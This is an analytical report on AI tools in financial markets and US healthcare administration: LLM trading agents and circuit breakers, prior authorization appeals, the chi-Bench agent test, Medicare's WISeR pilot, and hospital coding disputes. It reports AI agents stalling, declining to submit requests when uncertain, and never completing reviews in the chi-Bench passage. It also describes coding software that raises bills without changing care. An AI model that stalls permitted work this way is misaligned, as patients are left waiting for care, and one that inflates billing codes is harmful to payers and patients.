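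A real pause might have started in some of the runs where the simulated one didn't. Wang and Saxena describe a band around the plain five-minute average, but under the LULD Plan exchanges update the reference price only when it would change by at least 1%. In the example of the steady fall, the official reference would still be $99 after nearly three minutes, and the price would reach the band at $94.05. Whether it stayed there for the 15 seconds needed to start a pause would depend on the orders.

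A pause probably wouldn't have solved the problem. In the 2010-sized crash, the simulated pause started twice per run on average, but the DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. Their orders queued during the pause and went ahead when it ended.

### How far to trust the simulation

The agents are much simpler than the designs they stand for. They have no memory, don't debate with other agents and read only one headline. Wang and Saxena tested part of this gap with a prompt that added analysts' summaries and a risk manager, and both models they tried still sold on most headlines. In another check, Luna made live decisions in response to the simulated prices, and the market crashed as often as before. These are small tests, though, and the OpenAI model used is already a generation behind the one TradingAgents uses by default.

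Timing matters more. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, the headline caused a market crash in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but still did so in 97% of runs with 600. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented a crash with 200 agents but not with 400.

The number 400 means little by itself because it applies to a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to crash the price in every run. That is about 1% of the AI trading accounts the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same stock and follow the same model to have this effect.

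The value traders always know that the stock is worth $100 and never stop buying, unlike the buyers who withdrew in 2010 and 2015. In a real panic, the same agents could do more damage, and a freeze on their orders might not bring buyers back. The agents' market descriptions also contained nothing about halts, so the simulation can't show a magnet effect, in which agents that know the rules of the freeze might rush to sell before it starts.

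The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how likely such a crash is. It is better evidence that a price-based pause can miss a crash in which orders arrive over several minutes, and that a simple rule outside the model can react sooner than the model.

### What a breaker needs

A circuit breaker has to measure the right quantity. In 2015 the official index contained prices from the previous week. That fault was evidently gone by 16 March 2020, because the index reached the threshold one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had completed their opening auctions. The MWCB Working Group considered using the price of SPY or the E-mini instead of the index, since those prices are always up to date. It decided against this because a burst of orders can briefly distort the price of any single product and cause a needless halt.

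The magnet effect may also depend on which quantity triggers the halt. In a mathematical model, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found that a halt based on volatility had milder side effects than one based on the price level. Traders can easily see how far the price is from a fixed level, but a volatility threshold is presumably harder to trade ahead of.

The threshold also has to be low enough for a halt to come in time to help, but high enough not to trigger one on ordinary bad days. American exchanges have set thresholds both too high and too low. They introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day, and set the thresholds in points. The first threshold, 250 points, was then a fall of 12%. As the Dow rose, each point represented a smaller percentage. Even though the exchanges had raised the threshold to 350 points, the first halt under these rules, on 27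 October 1997, came after a fall of only 4.5%. A second halt closed the market early that day. SEC staff found little evidence that buyers had been running out, and noted that the Dow had fallen by at least 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945.

Exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10%. In the Flash Crash the Dow fell about 9%, so trading did not halt. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt, because the steep drop came after 2:30 p.m., when the rules no longer allowed one at that level. The freeze in the 2026 simulation involves the same compromise between missing a crash and halting needlessly. Its stricter setting stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times an hour when nothing was wrong, and a looser setting stopped them 1.5 times an hour.

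Finally, a breaker needs a safe state to pause in. Wang and Saxena's 3% loss limit stops an agent from trading and leaves it doing nothing. When they replaced it with a stop order that used the same measurement and threshold but sold the agent's shares, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. This is the kind of cascade that Stop Logic is meant to interrupt in the E-mini.

Trading also has to restart safely after a halt. By March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe's BZX exchange could extend a reopening auction if the price would fall outside the permitted range. Funds on those exchanges were less likely to pause again soon after a market-wide halt than funds on Nasdaq, which had no such rule then but has since added one.

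Doing nothing is fairly safe for a shareholder who can wait, but less safe for a patient who needs treatment or a hospital whose payment disputes are subject to the 90-day waiting period in federal arbitration.

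## Prior authorization and appeals with AI on both sides

Delay is usually harder on a patient waiting for an insurer's approval, who may be in pain, than on a shareholder waiting out a trading halt. Insurers and providers have both bought AI tools partly to shorten the wait for approval. The tools can make individual steps much quicker, but it is far less certain that they reduce the number of steps.

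### What each side's software does

A provider's software searches the patient's electronic record for notes and test results, drafts an explanation of why the patient needs the treatment, fills in the insurer's form, and checks that nothing is missing. After a denial, it can draft an appeal, and some tools estimate which denials the insurer is likely to reverse.

*The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* (Collins, 2026) describes Blue, a product developed by the Indiana nose specialist Bradford Bichey. Blue writes clinical notes from the conversation during a visit. If someone says "United", it also drafts a prior authorization request that fits UnitedHealthcare's published requirements. For a nasal endoscopy, the draft states that a routine examination didn't show enough of the deeper nasal passages and that the procedure wasn't for routine screening, presumably because insurers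 exclude such screening.

Bichey built Blue because he thought insurers were using AI. A few years ago, they began sending him about 50 demands at a time, up from about five, for repayment or documents on past cases. The letters were oddly worded.

An insurer's software sorts requests by complexity, extracts facts from the attached records and compares them with the plan's medical policy. It then recommends a decision or passes the request to a nurse or doctor, and it can draft the resulting letter. Mello and colleagues report that one large insurer has 1,000 AI tools of all kinds, which they consider too many to oversee properly.

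They also report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have used AI, so doctors often have to guess whether it was involved. Collins describes an eight-year-old with repeated ear infections whose insurer refused to cover surgery. The surgeon, Yolanda Troublefield, had recorded the diagnosis as "recurrent otitis media", but the plan for that day's visit mentioned "acute otitis media", a single infection. She thinks the insurer's AI looked at only one part of the note, though a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake.

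Patients have their own AI services. Claimable charges $50 a case and covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. Its developers restrict the software to selected medical studies, insurance law, past appeals and clinical policies to keep it from inventing evidence. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, drafts appeals for free in under two minutes (HealthWell Foundation, 2026). Sheer Health combines AI with human staff. It answers questions about bills and coverage for free and charges patients to handle disputes (Vollers, *AI vs. AI*, 2025).

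*AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that software has begun to take over telephone calls as well. Time on hold has presumably limited how often providers ask about a request, but an AI agent can wait at very little cost.

### One request, six steps

The following sequence shows how exchanges over the request for 18 physical therapy sessions could multiply. It is invented, but it uses only the kinds of functions described above.

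1. The provider's software drafts a request for 18 sessions and submits it before the patient has left the building.
2. The insurer's software finds that the plan's policy supports 12 sessions and that the request doesn't state how far the patient can bend the knee. It sends a query.
3. The provider's software finds a two-month-old measurement in the record and sends it.
4. The policy requires a measurement from the past 30 days, so the insurer's software sends another query. A therapist has to see the patient again.
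5. The provider's software sends the new measurement. The insurer's software recommends approving 12 sessions and refusing six, and a clinician signs the partial denial.
6. The provider's software estimates that the insurer reverses most denials of this kind and drafts an appeal. Another doctor at the insurer has to read it.

Without the software, the provider's staff might have sent one request and accepted the 12 sessions. The extra messages cost almost nothing to send, but they create work for the therapist and the insurer's doctors. Filing the appeal takes little effort. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on imitations of insurers' websites, an agent disputes a claim by finding it, clicking a button, typing a reason, attaching documents and submitting the form.

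Software lowers the total cost of a dispute only if the cost per cycle falls faster than the number of cycles grows. PHTI estimates that a submission cycle costs the two sides about $70 combined. If software cut that to $35, two cycles would cost as much as one did before. At $7, ten cycles would. A 90% cut is plausible for messages between programs, but not for cycles in which a doctor has to read the file.

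PHTI took its cost figures from a 2024 study by Nikhil Sahni and colleagues, so the figures mostly predate the current tools. No comparable figure seems to exist for a cycle with AI on both sides.

### How strong the evidence of bot wars is

The main evidence of "bot wars" comes from several participants at PHTI's January workshop, held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not who said it. One provider said, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing." The participants run these systems, so their accounts deserve some weight. But PHTI didn't count messages per request before or after either side adopted AI, and outsiders can't check how common the problem is.

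PHTI also concludes that AI "has not reduced overall system-level costs", but its explanation is more cautious. PHTI says nobody has yet shown a lower average cost per claim once the price of the AI is included, and that it is too soon to tell whether individual organizations will save money overall. The conclusion therefore rests on a lack of evidence for savings rather than a measurement showing that there are none. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (July 2026), a podcast with PHTI's director, still described the effect on national spending as an open question.

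Bruce Scott, a former president of the American Medical Association, predicted to Collins that software will "eventually" tell him how to document a case for approval, and that the insurer's AI will then get smarter and deny it anyway. Bichey says his own practice has seen the opposite. He hasn't needed a peer-to-peer call in two years, he says, because his requests are better documented, and he usually handles an appeal by resending the same note and pointing to the paragraph the insurer overlooked. He has a product to promote, but his account suggests that better first requests can prevent later exchanges.

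Denials seem to have become more common. Vollers cites a 2025 Experian survey in which 41% of providers said that insurers denied more than 10% of their claims, up from 30% three years earlier. Insurers were adopting AI during those years, but the survey asked providers for their impressions and can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of changes in policies, patients or billing.

### When software predicts who will give in

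In a policy brief summarizing their January 2026 *Health Affairs* article, Mello and colleagues warn that a tool that predicts whether an appeal will succeed may learn from the insurer's past behavior and so reward insurers that refuse to back down. This problem would remain even if the number of appeals stayed the same.

Suppose two insurers wrongly deny the same $200 test. The first reverses 80% of these denials on appeal, and the second reverses 20%. If an appeal costs the provider $50 in staff time, it is worth filing when the chance of success is above 25%.

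| | Yielding insurer | Stubborn insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an appeal succeeds | 80% | 20% |
| Expected payment from an appeal | $160 | $40 |
| Expected gain after the $50 cost | $110 | −$10 |
| Software's advice | Appeal | Don't appeal |

The stubborn insurer now keeps the money from every wrongful denial. Since nobody appeals, no new decisions correct the 20% estimate, and the first insurer has a reason to become more stubborn too. An outside reviewer could change this, but only if someone appeals a case to that level.

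Cheaper appeals would weaken this effect. If software cut the cost of an appeal to $5, the provider would gain $35 on average by appealing against the stubborn insurer, so it would appeal against both. The problem is therefore worst when a provider uses AI to choose which denials to appeal but people still write the appeals.

An insurer's software can similarly entrench errors if it learns from past decisions and treats old denials as correct. In Medicare Advantage, nearly nine in ten denials are never appealed, so an insurer's records contain no correction for most of its mistakes.

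Mello and colleagues draw on existing research, vendors' descriptions of their products and ethical assessments of tools at Stanford Health Care. They present entrenchment as a risk but don't measure how often it happens. The mechanism is still convincing, and it doesn't require bad intent from the tool's developers.

### How well agents do both jobs

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can handle a whole case without help. The team, from the company Actava AI and several universities and hospitals, built a simulator with 20 healthcare applications and 50 invented patients. The agents could consult a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures and medical policy.

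An agent in the provider's role had to check coverage, gather evidence, submit the request and respond to the insurer's next action. An agent in the insurer's role had to compare the request with the plan's policy, take it through review by a nurse and a physician, and issue a decision. Each role had 25 tasks, and an attempt counted only if it passed every check. GPT-5.5 did best as the provider and Claude Opus 4.6 as the insurer.

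| Tasks completed correctly | Provider's role | Insurer's role |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 29.3% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.5, three attempts out of three | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5, all 25 cases in one session | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 18.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, three attempts out of three | 12.0% | 40.0% |

When GPT-5.5 was given all 25 provider cases in one session, it opened many of them but never submitted a request. The 8% it got right were presumably cases where submitting nothing was correct. A hospital could avoid this by giving each case its own session.

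The team then had two GPT-5.5 agents, one on each side, work through 23 cases together. They completed none correctly, although the provider's agent alone had succeeded in 30.4% of the same cases. The drop to zero is less dramatic than it looks, because if each side independently gets about 30% of cases right, both will be right in only about 10%, or roughly two of the 23. With so few cases, chance could easily turn two successes into none.

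In 18 of the failed cases, the physician's decision on the insurer's side was never finished. Five cases required a peer-to-peer review, a live conversation between the two sides' clinicians, but neither agent requested one in any of them. Two reviews took place where none was required. The agents mostly stalled rather than arguing endlessly, and a stalled request affects the patient much as a denial would.

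When Chen and colleagues removed the procedures from the handbook, GPT-5.5's score as the insurer fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. But more guidance didn't always help. As the provider, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with both the procedures and the medical policies removed than with only one of them removed, because with one remaining it kept checking details and declined to submit if it was uncertain, while with neither it went ahead and submitted.

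An attempt by GPT-5.5 cost $1.29 on average, so fifteen attempts would cost less than the $20 that PHTI gives as the low estimate for a provider's submission cycle. A provider that cared only about volume could afford to send many poor requests, and the insurer would have to review them.

The test has no full comparison with human staff, who might also fail many cases under such a strict standard. It used models from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and no scores for newer models seem to have been published. Current models are considerably stronger, so the percentages are better treated as a minimum for what agents can do now.

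### The case for more appeals

More appeals could be an improvement. In Medicare Advantage, patients and providers appeal only about one denial in nine, and four in five of those appeals succeed. If many of the other denials are also wrong, software that makes appealing easy will help patients overturn mistakes they now accept.

The new appeals could be worth their cost even if most of them failed. Suppose someone had appealed all 3.6 million denials that went unchallenged in 2024, and only 30% had succeeded. Insurers would have reversed about 1.1 million more denials. At $60 to $80 per appeal for both sides together, each reversal would have cost $200 to $270. An appeal probably costs more than $60 to $80, because a doctor has to read it. But even at three times that amount, the cost of a reversal would be small compared with the cost of many of the disputed treatments.

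A success rate of 30% may be too high or too low. Vollers cites a different analysis by KFF in which patients appealed fewer than 1% of denials and lost more than half of those appeals. According to PYMNTS, Claimable says that about three in four of its users get their denials reversed. That figure covers people who sought help with conditions the company had chosen to support, and it can't show how many of them would have won with an ordinary letter.

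A well-written appeal also can't fix every mistake. Mathew Evins, a 68-year-old in Florida, learned 48 hours before back surgery that his insurer wouldn't cover it. Vollers reports that he appealed with his doctor and then wrote a letter with a chatbot, but both failed. Sheer Health then found a coding error in his medical records and dealt with the insurer, which approved the surgery about three weeks later.

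Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told Vollers that patients may not notice when an impressive letter misstates the medical facts. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act for patients, points out that an agent can't take back an appeal after filing it or retrieve medical records it has sent to the wrong party. Patients have only a few levels of appeal, and a careless letter can waste one.

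### Approval during the visit

Some insurers and software firms are trying to prevent disputes by checking the request while the patient is still with the doctor. In the physical therapy example, the doctor would see at once that the insurer could approve 12 sessions and what evidence it wanted for the other six. A therapist could then measure the knee before the patient went home, which would prevent most of the later exchanges.

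The most striking results come from Optum Rx, a drug benefit manager owned by the same company as UnitedHealthcare. It reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information in a pilot with the Cleveland Clinic. PHTI notes that these results are self-reported, and Optum has an interest in the system's success. The results are still plausible, because software is good at finding missing documents and insurers have one less reason to refuse a request that is complete the first time. But a fall in appeals alone can't show whether patients got the right treatment.

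Other projects include Optum Real, a broader platform, and a collaboration between the insurer Highmark and Abridge, which makes software for documenting visits. PHTI considers all of these far from ready for general use. Each insurer has its own medical policies, and a program that retrieves them instantly doesn't remove the differences between them. Doctors and insurers would still disagree about borderline cases.

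In June 2025, more than 50 health plans promised faster answers to prior authorization requests, aiming by 2027 to respond in real time to at least 80% of electronic requests that have complete documentation. Only 40% of prior authorizations are fully electronic. If that share doesn't change, the promise would cover at most about a third of all requests.

### Medicare's pilot in six states

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until January 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, then began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS hired six private companies to review prior authorization requests and encouraged them to use AI, but a clinician must review every denial.

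WISeR's contractors have a direct financial interest in denials. CMS normally pays Medicare contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays these companies a percentage of the savings (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). The companies earn nothing from a denial that a patient or provider successfully appeals. CMS also adjusts their pay for quality, but low scores reduce it by only 5% to 10%, according to records that EFF, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

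Suppose the contractor's share were 10% (an invented figure) and the treatment cost $1,000. The contractor would earn $100 from a denial that stood and nothing from an approval. Even with a low quality score, it would keep at least $90. It would lose the whole $100 if an appeal succeeded, so the financial check on wrongful denials depends heavily on how many people appeal. Software that helped providers appeal would strengthen that check.

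Two of the contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF. Virtix, which reviews requests in Washington, denied more than it approved. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests not approved at first, which suggests that their review was more than a formality. Medicare Advantage insurers approve about 92% of requests, but a lower rate is unsurprising for WISeR because CMS picked its services on suspicion of waste.

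Many answers came late. Contractors were supposed to respond within three days, but one request waited 83 days. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Hanson also cites a hospital association's survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, which found that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Genzeon and the Arizona contractor, Zyter, mostly blamed the rushed start.

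Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and planned to approve every request until it was. Approving every request is a sensible fallback for a review system, since a fault then leads to treatment instead of a wait. Some Ohio providers still complained of long delays, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number, according to EFF.

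The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* gives the main results.

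| Fall in use compared with other states | January–March | April–June | Both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | about 21% | about 9% | 15% |
| Other WISeR services | 21% | 18% | about 20% |

Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out showed no decline, which is good evidence that prior authorization caused the drop. The study doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the other states had no prior authorization for these services, and a pilot with only human reviewers might have led to the same drop. It also can't show whether the patients who went without treatment needed it.

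The check's fading effect on injections may be the best measurement so far of one side adapting to the other. Barnett, who is also a physician, suggests that doctors may be learning the new system quickly. If so, the check lost more than half its effect on injections within three months. But contractors were also fixing their early faults, and delays in the first quarter may have pushed some injections into the second. Nobody has reported how many of these doctors used AI to write their requests.

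Barnett also asks whether the extra paperwork is worthwhile if it hardly changes who gets care. In the second quarter, about 91 of every 100 injections that would otherwise have taken place still did. If each of those 91 needed one request, at PHTI's figure of $60 to $80 per request, the paperwork cost roughly $5,500 to $7,300 to avoid nine injections, or $600 to $800 per injection avoided.

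## Hospital billing codes and insurers' automatic reductions

An insurer that approves an operation in advance doesn't know exactly what it will pay, because the price depends on the codes the provider bills afterwards. AI now helps providers find more codes that raise the price. Some insurers have responded with software that replaces billed codes with lower-paying ones (downcoding) and with payment cuts that apply to every provider.

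### From a conversation to a payment

For an office visit, the provider bills a level that reflects how complex the visit was, and level 5 pays the most. For a hospital stay, insurers mostly pay a single price that depends on the diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category such as vaginal delivery or major bowel surgery. Many categories have two or three price tiers, and a stay moves up a tier if the hospital lists a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication. Insurers pay more for these patients because they usually need more care, but the higher price applies whether or not a particular patient received more care.

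AI affects the billing code at two points. Ambient scribes listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and write the clinical note, often with details that a hurried doctor would leave out. Coding software then searches the notes, test results and list of known problems for more diagnoses to bill.

PHTI cites a health system where level 5 visits by established patients rose 5%, level 4 visits rose 7%, and revenue rose by an average of $1,004 per provider per month after it introduced a scribe. These figures come from a report on one vendor's product, so they may overstate the gains. PHTI also cites a study in which scribes saved each physician only about two hours a year. If both findings are typical, the higher codes are worth far more to a practice than the time saved.

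One line on a hospital bill can change the price. For example, a woman has an uncomplicated delivery, and a blood test the next morning shows low hemoglobin. Her doctor orders iron tablets and a second test but doesn't write down a diagnosis. The hospital bills the lowest tier, and the insurer pays $10,000 (the prices here are invented).

At a hospital with coding software, the software finds the same test result and proposes the diagnosis "acute posthemorrhagic anemia", a shortage of red blood cells caused by bleeding. If the hospital adds the diagnosis and the patient has no other listed complication, her stay moves up a tier and the insurer pays $12,000 for the same care. If her plan charges her 20% of the bill, she pays $400 more.

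### What the Blue Cross study found

This diagnosis is the main example in the best-known study of the subject, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (2026). Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues analyzed hospital claims from plans with about 62 million members, covering April 2022 to March 2025. They work for Blue Health Intelligence, a data firm linked to the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They looked separately at hospitals where the share of maternity patients with this anemia code had grown by more than 30%.

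| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia code, fast-rising hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, fast-rising hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusions rose by half at the fast-rising hospitals, but they started so low that this added only about one transfusion for every 20 extra diagnoses. Wennberg and colleagues describe transfusions as relatively flat.

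The fast-rising hospitals also started 3.9 percentage points below the others, so nearly half of their 8.3-point increase only brought them up to the others' starting level. That part could easily be a correction of earlier under-recording. The rest is harder to explain this way, unless most hospitals also under-record the diagnosis.

The most direct evidence of wrong codes is an audit by one Blue Cross plan, which checked maternity records at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is strong evidence against that hospital system, but the system was one of the most extreme in the country, and the auditor was an insurer that pays the system's bills.

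To estimate the cost, Wennberg and colleagues compared what insurers paid with what they would have paid if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its earlier level. In simplified form:

extra spending = admissions × rise in complex share × price difference between tiers

If a hospital with 5,000 births a year coded 8.3 percentage points more of them as complex, and was paid $2,000 more for each, it would receive an extra $830,000 a year. By this method, coding accounted for about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. The method attributes the whole rise in complex admissions to coding, even if some patients were sicker.

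The study puts the cost of the anemia code alone at $22 million over the three years it covers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same amount for a single year, apparently by mistake. It also gives the much larger estimates that drew most of the attention, about $663 million in inpatient spending that may be tied to AI coding tools and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending that may be linked to more aggressive coding. Neither estimate appears in the study, and the association, a federation of the insurers, doesn't explain how it calculated them.

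### Whether AI caused the rise

A claim doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the code, so the researchers had to infer which hospitals used AI. They started with hospitals that had announced they used it, or whose vendors had. The association then looked nationwide for hospitals with the same billing pattern. This comes close to circular reasoning, because rising codes could mark a hospital as a likely AI user and then be counted as an effect of AI. Digital Health Insights points out that the research doesn't identify which AI tools hospitals used, if any.

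The timing is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Wennberg and colleagues treat 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, and 2024 and 2025 as the period when early adopters deployed it more widely. They report that the share of admissions coded as complex rose by 13.1 percentage points at the tenth of hospitals where it rose fastest, and by 4.2 points at the rest. But those figures compare a spring quarter with a winter one, and complex admissions are more common every winter. Averaging their quarterly figures over full years removes this seasonal effect.

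| Admissions coded as complex, year to March | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest-rising 10% of hospitals | 48.7% | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Other 90% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 53.6% |

(Only DRGs with more than one tier are included.)

The fastest-rising hospitals gained 4.6 points in the first year and 4.1 in the second. If new AI tools in 2024 had been the main cause, the rise should have sped up. The other hospitals gained only 1.3 points over the two years.

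This doesn't rule out AI as a cause. In a 2023 survey that the association cites, 46% of hospitals and health systems already used some AI in billing, so the baseline years already included some AI use. Something also clearly changed at a minority of hospitals. A new program that searches every chart for the same diagnosis would produce that kind of jump, but so could a new team of coders or a consultant. Hospital coding had been climbing long before generative AI, and Wennberg and colleagues cite studies that found the same trend in 2012–2016 and 2014–2019.

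Better evidence would compare hospitals before and after each one started using a tool, alongside similar hospitals that hadn't. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) describes research that does part of this. Trilliant Health, a data firm, picked six health systems that had announced they were using ambient scribes and found that all six had shifted toward higher office-visit codes between 2018 and 2024. But office-visit codes had been rising for a decade almost everywhere, so results from adopters alone can't show how much the scribes added to the rise.

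### The second estimate

In late September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association released another analysis, which several news outlets reported as showing that AI had added nearly $1 billion to costs. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that more intense billing for hospital stays cost Blue Cross companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025 combined, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of that. These companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total is less than $5 per member per year.

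In early 2023 hospitals billed 37% of these stays as complex, and by late 2025 they billed 40% that way, according to Wilkins (2026) in *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose 55% and those of excess acid in the body rose 33%. Anemia diagnoses also rose, but transfusions did not.

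The $942 million is an estimate of what more complex billing cost, whatever its cause. Luke Chalker, who co-wrote the analysis, told CNBC that multiple factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role" (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*). His colleague Razia Hashmi thinks upcoding, or billing a higher code than the care justifies, is the likelier explanation when one hospital diverges from a similar one. But she conceded to reporters that "there may be an element of correct coding there" (Muoio (2026), *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). These statements are much more cautious than the headlines. The September figure shouldn't be added to the March ones because the periods overlap.

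### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) calls the accusations unsubstantiated. It attributes higher codes to an older population with more chronic disease, and to simpler treatments moving out of hospitals, which leaves hospitals with sicker patients. A standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. The association adds that changes in coding rules have altered billing patterns, and that hospitals have legal and contractual duties to code correctly.

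These factors could explain a slow rise across all hospitals, but they can't easily explain why one diagnosis tripled among women giving birth at some hospitals and barely changed at others. Women in labor are not an aging population, and few of them could ever have been treated as outpatients. The 5% measure also depends partly on the disputed coding, since it normally comes from the DRGs that hospitals bill.

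Hospitals also accuse insurers of upcoding. Medicare pays private plans more for members with more recorded illnesses. According to the fact sheet, Congress's Medicare advisers reported in 2025 that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans. This suggests that both sides record more illness when doing so increases their payments, though it doesn't excuse a wrong hospital code.

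Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, makes the stronger objection that doctors treat many cases of postpartum anemia with iron, medication or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis false. Vendors similarly say that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

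Stack is right that transfusions are a poor test of whether a diagnosis is accurate, but they are a better test of whether it justifies a higher payment. A patient who goes home with iron tablets may well have anemia, but she probably cost the hospital little more than a patient without it. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate, but some raise the payment without affecting the patient's care. A coding program that adds only accurate diagnoses could therefore still make care more expensive.

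False codes can also do harm by staying in a patient's medical record. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that sells automation software to providers, worries that people will trust AI-generated diagnoses too much.

### How insurers cut back

*Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm PwC in which nearly 70% of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three trends raising costs for the coming year. One of PwC's authors said labor and supplies still account for more of the increase (Kim, 2026, *AI was supposed to cut health care costs*). A co-founder of Angle Health, a smaller insurer, told Becker's that the company mostly finds coding mistakes rather than abuse, and that providers fix the mistakes when asked (*Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*).

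PHTI describes several ways insurers respond. Some use algorithms to find unusually high office-visit codes and lower them automatically. Some compare each provider's codes with those of others who treat similar patients. Others pay less for certain add-on codes. PHTI notes that these programs vary, that insurers document them poorly, and that nobody yet knows how they affect total spending.

A typical downcoding decision might turn a level 5 visit worth $180 into a level 4 visit worth $130 (again, invented prices). If an appeal costs the provider $60 in staff time, it isn't worth filing even if it is certain to win, so the insurer keeps the $50 whether or not the original code was right. Cigna could likewise expect few appeals against its small PxDx denials. If software cut the cost of an appeal to $5, the provider would gain by appealing whenever its chance of winning was above one in ten,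 and the insurer would have to read the records it had skipped.

The American Hospital Association says that insurers often reverse these reductions on appeal, but gives no rate. For denials in general, the Cleveland Clinic says that insurers at first deny more than 15% of its claims, and that the share falls below 2% after appeals. Its chief financial officer, Dennis Laraway, calls the effort unsustainable for both sides. He also says that the clinic builds its own checking software to keep up with insurers' changing rules, which is some evidence that providers and insurers adapt to each other.

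Another weakness of comparing doctors with their peers is that the standard moves with the peers, so the comparison catches a doctor whose billing rises first but misses a rise across a whole region. Suppose an insurer reviews any doctor who bills level 5 at more than one and a half times the local average. If the average is 10%, the limit is 15%. If scribes raise the average to 14%, the limit becomes 21%, and a doctor can bill more level 5 visits than before without triggering a review.

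According to PHTI, several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn downcoding policies after opposition from providers and scrutiny from state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in the 2026 session to restrict insurers' use of AI for downcoding, and Becker's mentions a New Hampshire proposal to limit AI in claims audits. Such laws would protect a doctor when an algorithm wrongly lowers the code for a complex visit. But they wouldn't restrict software that raises codes, and an insurer that can't automatically challenge individual bills might offer every provider lower rates instead.

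### Who pays for a cut that applies to everyone

PHTI warns that insurers' cuts may hurt providers that never adopted AI coding tools, because these providers lose revenue along with everyone else but had no gains from AI. Hospitals without such tools appear more likely to be small, rural or independent, based on federal data. The data are only a rough guide because they cover predictive AI, a broader category than scribes and coding software. PHTI doesn't measure how much money these hospitals have lost.

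Suppose each hospital earns $100 for the same care, and AI coding raises a hospital's billing by 5%. That is close to the 5.1% revenue gain one vendor announced at the health system Mercyhealth. The insurer then cuts all its prices by the same percentage until its total spending is back where it started.

| Share of hospitals using AI coding | Price cut | Hospital with AI earns | Hospital without AI earns |
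|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | $104.0 | $99.0 |
| 60% | 2.9% | $101.9 | $97.1 |
| 100% | 4.8% | $100.0 | (a lone holdout: $95.2) |

A hospital without AI loses more each time a rival adopts it. However many rivals have adopted it, the hospital could earn about $5 more by doing the same, so adoption is worthwhile if the software costs less than that. Once every hospital has adopted it, each earns $100 again but has to pay for the software. As with faster trading equipment, each hospital's choice makes sense, but the group ends up worse off. The insurer's payment cut in response to AI has limited its own spending, but has also given the remaining hospitals a reason to buy the software.

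### Changing the price instead

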